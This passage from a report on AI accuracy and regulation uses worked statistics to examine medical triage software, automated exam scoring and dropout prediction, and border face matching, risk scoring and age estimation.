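| Refuse release | A record of why the other choices do not control the risk | None, because nobody may use the software |

Retraining takes the longest. The retrained software must flag at least 130 of 150 new bleeds from type C scanners to meet the 80% minimum. A version with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about a third of the time. If one head scan in ten shows a bleed, the developer needs about 1,500 scans to find 150 bleeds, all from patients whose images were not used in training or in the first test.

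Excluding type C scanners is faster because the first test already covers the other scanners, on which the software flagged 486 of 520 bleeds (93%, interval 91% to 95%). The software should read the scanner model from the data stored with each image and reject type C scans, along with any scan whose source it cannot identify. A warning in the manual is a weak safeguard because busy staff may overlook it.

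Human review works only if staff catch what the software misses. Suppose radiologists promptly read all 80 type C scans with a bleed and accept every correct flag. If they find 20 of the 24 bleeds the software missed, final sensitivity is 95%, with a lower limit of 88%. If they trust the software too much and find only 12, sensitivity is 85% and the lower limit is 76%, which is too low to pass. The trial must therefore use staff who can see the software's output. Review also removes most of the benefit in this case, because the software is used to decide which scans can wait, and radiologists would have to read every type C scan promptly.

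A regulator should refuse approval if the software cannot tell which scanner produced an image, or if the developer cannot explain the weak result and the cause might also affect untested scanners.

In this example, the developer should release the software for types A and B, block type C and retrain the model. The label could read: "Do not use with type C scanners. In testing, the software flagged 56 of 80 bleeds (70%) on these scanners, compared with 486 of 520 (93%) on types A and B." In the US, the developer could put the test on 150 bleeds in its change plan and add type C without a new submission once the retrained model passes. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

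After release, the developer should track results by scanner model and software version, because an update to a type A scanner can change its images too.

### How much evidence regulators should demand

Developers argue that extra demands keep useful tools from patients. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* cites software that detects cancer in tissue samples. Device law already requires the software's maker to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product, so the association believes a separate AI assessment would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays in patient access among the reasons for the revision. The Council's progress report adds that shortages emerged and some critical devices left the market after the current rules took effect.

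Part of the problem is that certification is slow and unpredictable. The EU can address this without lowering the standard of evidence. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new rules on notified bodies' quotations and timelines, although these bodies doubt they have the resources to comply.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access and discourage investment. Patients can lose a lot when an effective tool is delayed. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI support would find 140 more cancers a year in a programme that screens 100,000 women, though some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

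Critics reply that weaker requirements transfer the risk to patients. During the debate on the AI Act amendment, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to moving devices to Section B, arguing that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations that go with it. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* criticises the Council's position for reducing both independent checks and AI safety requirements. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, which earn money from assessments that MedTech Europe's members have to pay for. The association proposes lighter checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety.

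The scanner example partly supports the critics, because a hospital that sees 20 bleeds a year on its type C scanner would need four years to collect the 80 cases that exposed the weakness. The model would miss bleeds in the meantime. The developer can pool cases from many hospitals before release. If regulators do not require this, the testing is left to individual hospitals, which have fewer cases.

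The industry's objection to duplicate assessments is reasonable, but it concerns only how many bodies check the evidence and how often. A single assessment under device law could still require representative data and results for each group if the Commission writes those duties into the device rules. Otherwise, the move to Section B would remove requirements that current device law does not replace.

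The argument about delay is harder to settle because the benefits of most authorised devices are uncertain too. The Swedish trial makes it possible to estimate what patients would lose if a device were delayed by a year, but few devices have evidence of that quality. Prospective trials take time, so regulators could reserve them for the riskiest uses, such as software that clears scans no doctor will read. Publishing subgroup results that a developer already has would hardly delay a release.

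## Education: scoring exams and flagging students at risk

No regulator approves exam-scoring software or dropout predictors before sale the way the FDA authorises diagnostic software. Exam authorities usually set their own standard for a scoring engine, but schools often receive predictions about their students without any agreed standard.

### How an essay-scoring engine works

Texas uses software to score most written answers in its annual school tests, known as STAAR. Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 a year later. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the engine scored the reading and writing tests:

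1. Human scorers mark a sample of answers to each question. Two people mark every essay, and each gives up to 3 points for ideas and 2 for language conventions.
2. The software measures features of each answer, such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, along with features related to its meaning.
3. For essays, one model learns to predict the first scorer's marks and another the second scorer's. The engine combines their probabilities and picks the most likely total.
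4. A further model learns to predict whether the engine's mark will match the final human mark. This provides a confidence score.
5. During the test period, people score a random tenth of the new answers. The contractor retrains the engine on some of these marks and then rescores every answer.

The last step reduces the distribution shift between older trial answers and the current year's. The engine can still learn any bias in the human marks. Those marks are also uncertain, since two trained scorers gave an essay the same mark for ideas only 61% to 70% of the time, depending on the grade.

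### Measuring agreement with human markers

The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

O_ij is the number of essays that a person marked i and the engine marked j. E_ij is the number we would expect if the engine gave out the same marks at random, which is the total of row i times the total of column j, divided by the number of essays. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

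Suppose a person and an engine mark the same 100 essays.

| Human mark | Engine: 0 | Engine: 1 | Engine: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 6 | 40 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

The marks differ by one point on 24 essays and by two points on 2, so the upper sum is 24 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 32. By chance, 48 essays would differ by one point and 18 by two, so the lower sum is 48 × 1 + 18 × 4 = 120. Kappa is 1 − 32/120, or about 0.73.

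The conventional acceptance criteria come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012) by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer:

- Kappa between the engine and human markers is at least 0.70.
- It is no more than 0.10 below kappa between two human markers.
- The engine's average mark is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, and within 0.10 for each group of students.

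The 0.70 minimum is fairly lenient because a correlation of that size accounts for only about half of the variation in human marks. Texas applies the overall criteria and also limits the loss in exact agreement on short answers to 5.25 percentage points.

On essays in the 2024 test sample, the Texas engine's kappa, a measure of its agreement with human scorers, ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. Even when kappa is high, many students can get a different mark from the engine than from human scorers. When scoring ideas in fourth-grade essays, the engine had a kappa of 0.88 but gave the same total as the human scorers on only 48.0% of essays. On 10.6%, its total differed from theirs by at least two points out of six.

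On short answers, the engine matched the final human mark 87.8% of the time, while two human scorers matched each other 84.8% of the time. This does not show that the engine was more reliable than a person, because it was tested mostly on answers that two people had already agreed on, while the human figure came from a broader random sample. On one tenth-grade question, the engine failed the criterion for exact agreement in the test sample, with 77.0% compared with 84.1% for two people. The Texas Education Agency reports that every question met all the criteria on the broader sample.

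### Where a passing engine can fail

Suppose that seven of the 100 essays in the example are written as dialogues, and all seven deserve 2 points. The engine gives 2 points to one of them, 1 point to four and 0 to the other two. These six errors are its only ones on essays that deserve 2 points. Kappa is still 0.73, and the engine and the person both give an average of 1 point. If kappa between two human scorers is 0.80, the engine passes every overall criterion, even though students who wrote dialogues lose on average more than half the marks they deserve.

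The criterion for groups would expose this failure region only if someone had recorded which essays were dialogues. Kappa would not help within the group, because when every essay deserves the same mark, kappa is 0 even if the engine gets all but one right. Testers should compare average marks and count large errors instead.

The Texas engine also gives an automatic zero to essays with fewer than nine words, essays that mostly copy the question or reading passage, and answers written mainly in Spanish on an English test. It does not send these answers to a human scorer. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of third-grade essays received an automatic zero.

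Most of these zeros may be correct, but the routine checks would probably miss the wrong ones. The random sample appears to exclude essays with automatic zeros, since it contained 8.5% of third-grade essays, a tenth of those left after the automatic zeros. The agreement figures also exclude these essays. If a student quoted the passage at length, added a short but good argument and wrongly received a zero, the engine's measured accuracy would not change.

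The agency sends answers to a human scorer when they contain many words absent from the engine's training data. Human scorers agreed with the engine on nearly all of these answers, and the agency has suggested that it could stop sending them. High average agreement is a weak reason to stop. If most of these answers are gibberish, the engine's scores can match human scores almost every time and still be wrong for the rare student who uses unusual vocabulary well.

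Padded text causes the opposite error. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built a program that generated meaningless essays full of long words. Commercial scoring engines gave some of these essays high marks. An exam authority can test for this weakness by changing an essay that has already been marked and scoring it again. Repeating a paragraph should not raise the mark, and replacing the essay with a fluent one on another topic should lower it sharply.

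English learners may make many language errors while expressing good ideas, so an engine that relies too much on spelling could mark their ideas too low. Scoring errors can also favour a group. Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali (2012) compared human and machine marks on two large international tests and found them similar for most groups, but the engine gave test takers from mainland China higher marks than people did. Texas checks its engine separately for students who are still learning English, and people score all answers to the Spanish version of the test.

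### Language models as markers

An exam board can ask a general-purpose language model to apply a mark scheme without first training it on thousands of marked answers. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, compares this approach with older marking engines. An older engine gives the same answer the same mark every time, while a language model may not. The board also cannot inspect or control all the data from which the language model learned, so the model may have biases that did not come from human examiners.

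Inconsistent marking is a particular problem near a grade boundary. If the boundary is 60 and a model gives the same script 59 marks half the time and 60 the other half, chance decides the student's grade. An exam board can measure this inconsistency by having the model mark a sample of scripts several times.

Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang (2024), of the testing organisation ETS, had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 essays by US school students without giving it any marked examples. On a scale from 1 to 6, its marks were on average about 0.9 points lower than the human marks overall, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. Adding 0.9 points to every mark would correct the overall average but leave Asian American students about 0.2 points too low on average. GPT-4o is now an old model, so an exam board would have to repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

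e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a more favourable result. In one project, AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, and passed low-confidence cases to people. The association, whose members include technology providers, argues that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, so AI does not need to be perfect to improve marking. That is a fair comparison to ask for, but an agreement rate says little without the range of possible marks, the human agreement rate and results for each group.

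Joanna Williamson concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. Each qualification needs evidence from its own question types and students. High agreement with examiners is not enough, because a marking system could achieve it by rewarding length or another feature the exam is not meant to assess.

### What exam authorities allow

In England, an exam board may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) says that its rules require human judgement, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. It defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*.

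Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 and set out how it would support safe innovation. Its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Exam boards may still use AI to check human marking. For example, software could mark every script after the examiner and refer the scripts with the largest disagreements to a senior examiner. This check would miss errors that the examiner and the software share.

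Texas lets the engine decide most marks alone. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires that people score at least 25% of the answers to each English-language test and that a human mark always replace the engine's. In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of 9.7 million reading and writing answers, with the share ranging from 23.6% to 37.5% across questions.

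| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Unusual answer | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The random check lets the state estimate the engine's accuracy. Referring low-confidence cases to human scorers is a form of abstention. The engine performed poorly on these cases, which suggests that its confidence score identifies difficult answers. The human scorers do not see the engine's mark, so automation bias cannot affect them.

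News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports an official estimate that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Texas can justify relying on its engine more easily than an English exam board could justify relying on a general language model, because Texas has thousands of marked answers to each question and collects a new random sample during every test. The weak point is the answers that its checks exclude. Sending 2% of the automatic zeros to human scorers in spring 2024 would have added about 6,500 essays to the 942,000 they already scored.

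### Predicting who will drop out

An early-warning system estimates the probability that a student will fail a course or leave school without graduating. Wisconsin ran one of the best-known systems from 2012 to 2023. It scored each student in grades six to nine using more than 40 facts about them, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020) explains that its software tried many models, selected some of the best and averaged their predictions.

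*Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) cites a model that predicted final grade outcomes with about 94% accuracy by the sixth week of a course. That accuracy means little if nearly everyone passes, so a school also needs to know how many struggling students the model finds and how many of its flags are false alarms.

Todd Feathers reported in The Markup in 2023 that when the system predicted a Wisconsin student would not graduate on time, it was wrong in nearly three quarters of cases. The state's own analysis had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

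*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe, 2023) examined whether the predictions improved graduation rates. It used nearly a decade of records to compare students just above and just below the cutoff for a higher risk label. These students are otherwise very similar, so a difference in their graduation rates would suggest that the label had an effect.

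Wisconsin's system ranked students accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received, so we cannot tell whether the help failed or schools never offered any.

Perdomo and colleagues also found that the state could direct help just as efficiently without individual scores, using only information about students' surroundings, such as their school and district. Dropout in Wisconsin was concentrated in disadvantaged schools, so the state could learn much of what it needed from which school a student attended. They argue that individual scores would still not make targeting more efficient even if they were highly accurate and effective help existed.

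### Whether predictions should drive decisions about individuals

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) makes a broader case against systems that base decisions on predictions about a person's future and are justified mainly by their accuracy. Life outcomes are hard to predict, the recorded outcome is often a poor stand-in for what matters, and people have little chance to contest a forecast. Even an accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision, because it estimates what will happen, not which action would help. A student who is about to leave school to support a family may have a very high risk score and gain nothing from extra maths lessons.

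*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is. On this view, flagging students treats dropping out as a defect in the student and draws attention away from the school. Better calibration or equal error rates would not address that objection.

The main argument for flagging students at risk is that schools cannot afford to help everyone. Suppose a district has 1,000 students, 100 of whom will drop out without help. Tutoring costs $500 per student and keeps one in ten of the future dropouts who receive it in school. A model flags 70 of the 100 future dropouts and 135 other students. One school in the district has 300 of the students, including 60 of the future dropouts.

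| Who gets tutoring | Students | Future dropouts reached | Total cost | Cost per dropout prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Everyone at the one school | 300 | 60 | $150,000 | $25,000 |
| Students whom the model flags | 205 | 70 | $102,500 | about $14,600 |

Individual prediction is the cheapest option here, but this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that many future dropouts attend other schools. If 90 of the 100 future dropouts attended the one school, tutoring everyone there would cost about $16,700 per dropout prevented and would reach 20 more future dropouts than individual prediction does. The second is that tutoring works equally well for all future dropouts. If those with the highest risk scores have the most difficult problems and tutoring prevents only 3% of dropouts among them, individual prediction's cost per dropout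 prevented rises to about $48,800.

Programmes that flag students at risk and organise help for them can work. Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*, cite experimental evidence that early-warning systems reduce absence and course failure. In a trial across 73 US high schools, Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues (2017) found that 10% of students were chronically absent in schools with such a programme, compared with 14% in the others. That programme used simple warning signs, such as attendance and failed courses, and gave staff a procedure for choosing and reviewing the help, so its success is weak evidence for complex individual risk scores.

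How a school uses a prediction should depend on the consequences of a false alarm. An unnecessary offer of tutoring wastes some money, and the student can decline it. Using the same score to keep a student out of an advanced course takes away an opportunity and may help make the prediction come true. Schools can reasonably use predictions to offer optional help, provided they compare this approach with simple rules and with schoolwide help. The evidence from Wisconsin does not support using predictions to restrict what a student may do.

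### Why education has fewer accuracy rules, and what appeals can repair

Diagnostic software can injure someone if it fails, so it comes under product safety laws that long predate AI. A scoring engine is part of an exam, and the exam authority is responsible for the result whether people or software do the marking. The AI Act lists several uses in education as high-risk, but it will not set a minimum kappa or a maximum false alarm rate.

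The correct answer is harder to establish in education than in medicine. A biopsy can show whether a tumour was malignant, while the right mark for an essay is the one that qualified examiners would agree on. Dropout predictions are hard to check because the help that follows a flag can change the outcome. If a flagged student receives tutoring and graduates, the flag may have been a false alarm or the tutoring may have worked. These difficulties make it hard to define a single accuracy limit, but regulators can still require results for each group of students, random human checks and trials of the help given to flagged students.

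Human re-marking can correct an individual exam result. In Texas, a school district can ask for a person to rescore an answer, including at a parent's request. The school pays $50 if the score stays the same, according to ESC Region 13's *STAAR and AI*. The fee discourages frivolous requests, but it may also make a student's chance of a correction depend on the school's budget.

Dallas had thousands of tests rescored, and about a third received higher scores. The engine's overall error rate could differ from a third, because the district chose which tests to submit and two human scorers often disagree as well. Texas could measure how much the engine contributes to scoring errors by having people rescore a random sample of machine-marked and human-marked answers without telling them which are which.

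Exam appeals in England may become harder if AI does more of the marking. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that the current system, in which a student can request a second human review, would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. He also said students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. An examiner can answer by pointing to the mark scheme, but a language model's explanation may not match how it produced the mark.

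An appeal also corrects only one answer. If a scoring engine consistently marks down answers written as dialogue, students who don't appeal keep their low marks. When an appeal reveals such an error, the exam authority should find similar answers and have people mark them all. Dropout predictions are even harder to correct, because students may never learn their scores, and a student the model missed has no decision to appeal. Schools can reduce the harm to missed students by letting them and their teachers ask for help even when the model hasn't flagged them.

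## Border control: matching faces and scoring travellers

A traveller whom a border system rejects or flags has to deal with an officer on the spot, often without knowing the system's output, whereas a student who doubts an exam mark can ask for a second opinion. Border authorities use four main kinds of system.

| Task | Question | Usual technique |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one verification | Is this traveller the person in the passport? | Deep learning with a decision threshold |
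| One-to-many search | Is this traveller among the faces on a list? | Deep learning with a decision threshold |
| Age estimation | Is this asylum seeker under 18? | Deep learning |
| Risk scoring | Should an officer examine this traveller or application more closely? | Often fixed rules that officials write, sometimes machine learning |

### How a gate compares two faces

A passport gate photographs the traveller and reads the photograph stored in the passport's chip. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers called a template, and the software scores how similar the two templates are. The gate opens if the score is above a set threshold.

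The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it declares a non-match. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so a false non-match rate is hard to interpret without the false match rate at the same threshold.

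The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software from developers around the world. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, one of these developers, summarises NIST's results as of 19 October 2026. The table shows the false non-match rates of the best and median developers.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa portrait and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
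| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Officers took the border photographs with a webcam. The kiosks took theirs without supervision, and many of those images show a tilted or partly cropped face. The lowest error rate with kiosk photographs was about 24 times the lowest rate with visa portraits, even though the kiosk test allowed ten times as many false matches. The choice of supplier also matters, because the median developer's software rejected about four times as many genuine travellers at the kiosk as the best developer's.

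### Differences by sex, age and region of birth

The two errors have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False non-matches depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera that does not adjust to very tall or short people photographs them at an angle. A border agency can reduce false non-matches with better equipment.

False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, because an algorithm may give pairs of different people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others. One possible reason is that the training data contained too few faces from those groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, gives results for one algorithm from 2023, with the same threshold for everyone. Each comparison paired two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

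| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The highest of these rates is about 220 times the lowest. Rates vary greatly between algorithms, and some developed in China have low false match rates on Chinese faces. An agency therefore needs results for the exact algorithm it plans to use.

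These comparisons within groups are the relevant ones for border security, because people who borrow or steal a passport usually choose one whose owner looks like them. With this algorithm, an older Nigerian woman's passport would be far easier to misuse than a young Polish man's.

Old photographs cause errors too. Grother reports that in a test of search software from 2024, the software missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored photograph had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The software was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60.

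### Why a gate does worse than a laboratory test

NIST tests software on existing photographs, but at a gate a traveller may stand in the wrong place, keep a hat on or walk away before the camera gets a usable image. If, for example, the software rejects 0.8% of genuine travellers and the camera fails to get a usable photograph of 3%, about 3.8% need an officer, nearly five times the software's own error rate.

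The gate may also run an older algorithm than the one at the top of NIST's list. Very small or blurred faces can increase both false matches and false non-matches, because two unrelated faces look more alike when little detail remains. A quality check should therefore reject such images before the network compares them.

Laboratory tests of false matches usually pair people who are not trying to deceive anyone. A real impostor may be the passport owner's twin or use a morph, a photograph that blends two faces so that both people can match it. Morphs are a particular risk where passport offices accept photographs that applicants supply. Software detects morphs more reliably at the border, where it can compare the passport photograph with a live one, than at the passport office, where it has only the suspect image.

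Tests with real users come closer to conditions at a gate. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that in tests by the US Department of Homeland Security, face matching for border control succeeded for at least 97% of people in every demographic group. The department designed the tests to detect differences of 5% or more, so they could have missed a difference between 99% success in one group and 97% in another, even though matching would fail three times as often in the second group. People aged 61 and over took a few seconds longer to use the equipment.

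### The legal limits for the EU Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System registers non-EU nationals who come for a short stay and stores their facial images and fingerprints. Unlike the AI Act, the system's rules contain numerical limits, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets out.

| Check | False match or false positive rate | Limit on missed matches |
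|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% | Below 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 0.05% | Below 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1.5% |
| Identification by face and fingerprint | 0.1% | Below 1% |

The limits for face verification allow the system to reject just under 1% of genuine travellers and accept 1 in 2,000 impostors. This false match rate is 500 times the one in NIST's tests on border photographs, so a good algorithm should easily meet the 1% limit on false rejections if the photographs are adequate. The system requires at least 120 pixels between the eyes, whereas NIST's border photographs averaged 38. There is no error limit for identification by face alone, although eu-LISA (2022), the EU agency that runs the system, lists it as a possible search.

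The limits apply to the error rate across all travellers, so a system can meet them and still have a failure region. If the system rejected 10% of genuine travellers in a group that makes up 5% of the total, and 0.5% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 0.975% and the system would pass.

The agency must measure accuracy at least monthly, on a representative sample of cases from selected border crossings. To find the false match rate, the software compares a traveller's image with those of other people drawn at random from the database. Most of these people will differ from the traveller in sex, age or origin and be easy to distinguish, so the result will understate the risk from an impostor who resembles the passport's owner. False non-matches are also hard to measure, because the travellers counted as genuine may include undetected impostors.

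EU countries phased the system in between October 2025 and April 2026. In December 2025, the airport association ACI Europe reported that border checks were taking up to 70% longer and that passengers were waiting up to three hours at peak times. Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months. These reports concern queues and staffing, so they do not show how often the software matched faces wrongly. But hurried registration can lead to later errors, because a poor image stays in the database and the software compares it with the traveller on the next trip. In its decision, the Commission warns that the quality of fingerprints can likewise affect the system for years after registration.

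### Searching for a face on a list

A one-to-many search has more opportunities for error because it compares each traveller with everyone on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ ≈ N × FMR

where FMR is the false match rate for one comparison and N is the number of people on the list. The approximation works when the result is small. With a list of 5,000 people and a false match rate of 1 in a million, about 0.5% of innocent travellers will match someone. An airport with 50,000 travellers a day would get about 250 false alerts. Some newer algorithms keep the false positive rate roughly constant as the list grows, so agencies have to test them on full searches.

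The make-up of the list can increase differences in false positives between groups. Grother gives an example of a list with 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is 1 in 10 million. If false matches occur only within groups, 1,000 searches for people in the first group produce about 200 false positives, while 1,000 searches for people in the second produce 8. In actual results, one algorithm returned a different East Asian woman in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not on the list.

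Face searches can be accurate when the list is short and the photographs are recent. In an older NIST simulation of flight boarding, the best algorithm recognised every passenger on 428 of 567 flights, each with 420 passengers. A passenger the algorithm misses can show a boarding pass instead.

Border officers usually review alerts, but comparing unfamiliar faces is hard for people too. In a 2015 study by David White and colleagues, passport staff who used face recognition software in their work were no better than untrained students at picking the right person from its results. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

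### Risk scores and the base-rate problem

Many systems for selecting travellers or applications use fixed rules instead of deep learning. ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visa-exempt visitors, uses rules to compare applications with risk indicators that combine facts such as age range, sex, nationality, residence, education and occupation. An official must review any application that matches and cannot refuse it solely because it matches. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the criteria for screening airline passenger records must be set in advance, which excludes self-learning systems that change the criteria without human involvement.

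Fixed rules are easier to inspect than a neural network, but when targets are rare, most of the travellers either one flags can be non-targets. If 1 traveller in 10,000 is a true target, and a score flags 90% of targets and 1% of everyone else, fewer than 1% of flagged travellers are targets.

| Per million travellers | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
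| Other travellers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 0.9% of the flagged travellers are targets, so 111 innocent people are flagged for every target. The score is still useful for choosing whom to check. If officers picked 10,089 travellers at random, they would find about one target instead of 90. Whether 9,999 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A brief look at a passport is a minor inconvenience, but a long interview or a refused visa can do serious harm.

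For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009%. By the rule of three, a test would have to screen about 33,000 innocent travellers without a false alarm to show that the rate is this low.

The 90% sensitivity is even harder to check. If officers examine only flagged travellers, nobody learns about the ten targets who passed. A random check of 10,000 unflagged travellers would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. The missing cases can also distort later rules. If officials examine one nationality more closely, they will find more violations in that group, and the records will seem to justify closer checks. Campaigners raised this problem in a legal challenge to a UK tool that sorted visa applications partly by nationality, and the Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020.

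In its 2022 ruling on passenger records, the Court of Justice cited evidence that human review in 2018 and 2019 found at least five of every six people flagged by automated screening to be false positives.

### iBorderCtrl and labels nobody had validated

iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and held trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. One of its tools was meant to detect lies. An animated border guard asked travellers questions through a webcam, and neural networks classified their answers as truthful or deceptive from small facial movements.

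James O'Shea and colleagues described an early test in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (2018). They recorded 32 people, some of whom played a traveller with something to hide. The system correctly classified about 74% of the deceptive answers and 76% of the truthful ones from people who were not in the training data.

The labels recorded whether the researchers had asked a participant to lie, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the system could recognise acted lies. A volunteer who pretends to hide something has little to lose, while an honest traveller may be frightened, tired or unused to cameras. Recording more volunteers in the same way would not have solved the problem, because scientists have not established that any facial movement reliably indicates lying.

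The accuracy would also have been far too low for routine use. If the same rates applied to individual travellers in the base-rate example, the system would flag 74 of the 100 targets and about 244,000 innocent people. In 2019, a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border and answered honestly, but the system classified four of the 16 answers as false. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows how an honest person could come under suspicion. When the politician Patrick Breyer sued for the project's documents, EU courts allowed the funding agency to withhold many of them to protect commercial interests.

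### What the AI Act exempts at the border

The AI Act would treat a system like iBorderCtrl's as high-risk rather than ban it. The Act's ban on inferring emotions applies only to workplaces and schools, and its high-risk list covers border lie detectors under polygraphs and similar tools. The provider would have to show that the system was accurate enough for its purpose, which would be difficult without valid labels.

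AI components of the EU's large databases, including the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS, have extra time, until 31 December 2030, to comply with the AI Act if they enter service before 2 August 2027. The Act's bans apply to them in the meantime.

The rule that two people must separately confirm a match may be waived for border control. It also covers only remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, so it probably would not cover a search that starts when a traveller looks into a kiosk camera.

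A second reviewer can greatly reduce the number of innocent people who face further action. If one officer wrongly confirms 10% of the 250 daily false alerts in the airport example, 25 innocent people a day are affected. With two officers who make independent errors, the number falls to two or three. The benefit is much smaller if the second officer sees the first one's decision.

Unlike most other high-risk systems, border systems also sit in a non-public section of the EU database, where travellers and researchers cannot look them up, and providers register less information about them.

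### Estimating the age of asylum seekers

When a person arrives in the UK without documents and says they are under 18, immigration officers may have to decide whether to treat them as a child. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a Home Office guide published in May, describes a plan to also give officers a software estimate of the person's age. The Home Office was testing the technology in 2026 and planned to introduce it at the border in 2027, but was not yet using it for real decisions when it published the guide.

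For people aged about 16 to 18, even the best systems' age estimates are wrong by about 2.5 years on average. An error of that size can easily cause a 17-year-old to be classed as an adult, or an 18-year-old as a child.

The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports analysed NIST's results for software that Cognitec, the Home Office's chosen supplier, submitted in April 2026. The software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults when given good photographs from immigration offices, and more than two thirds when given border photographs, which are often poorly lit or show the face at an angle (NIST, 2026). The Home Office found that photographs from first encounters were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people, so the border results may be closer to what officers would see.

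Across all the types of photograph in NIST's data, the software classed more than half of West African 16-year-olds as adults, but fewer than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. Lighthouse Reports also obtained an internal Home Office report on seven algorithms, in which the best supplier's average error for girls under 18 from Sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years. In 2025, officials questioned the ages of more people from Sub-Saharan Africa than from any other group.

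One way to protect children is to set a higher "challenge age", below which the system treats everyone as a child. Raising it from 18 to 24 reduces the number of children classed as adults but increases the relative gap between groups. With a challenge age of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classed as an adult. With a challenge age of 24, the West African child was more than ten times as likely.

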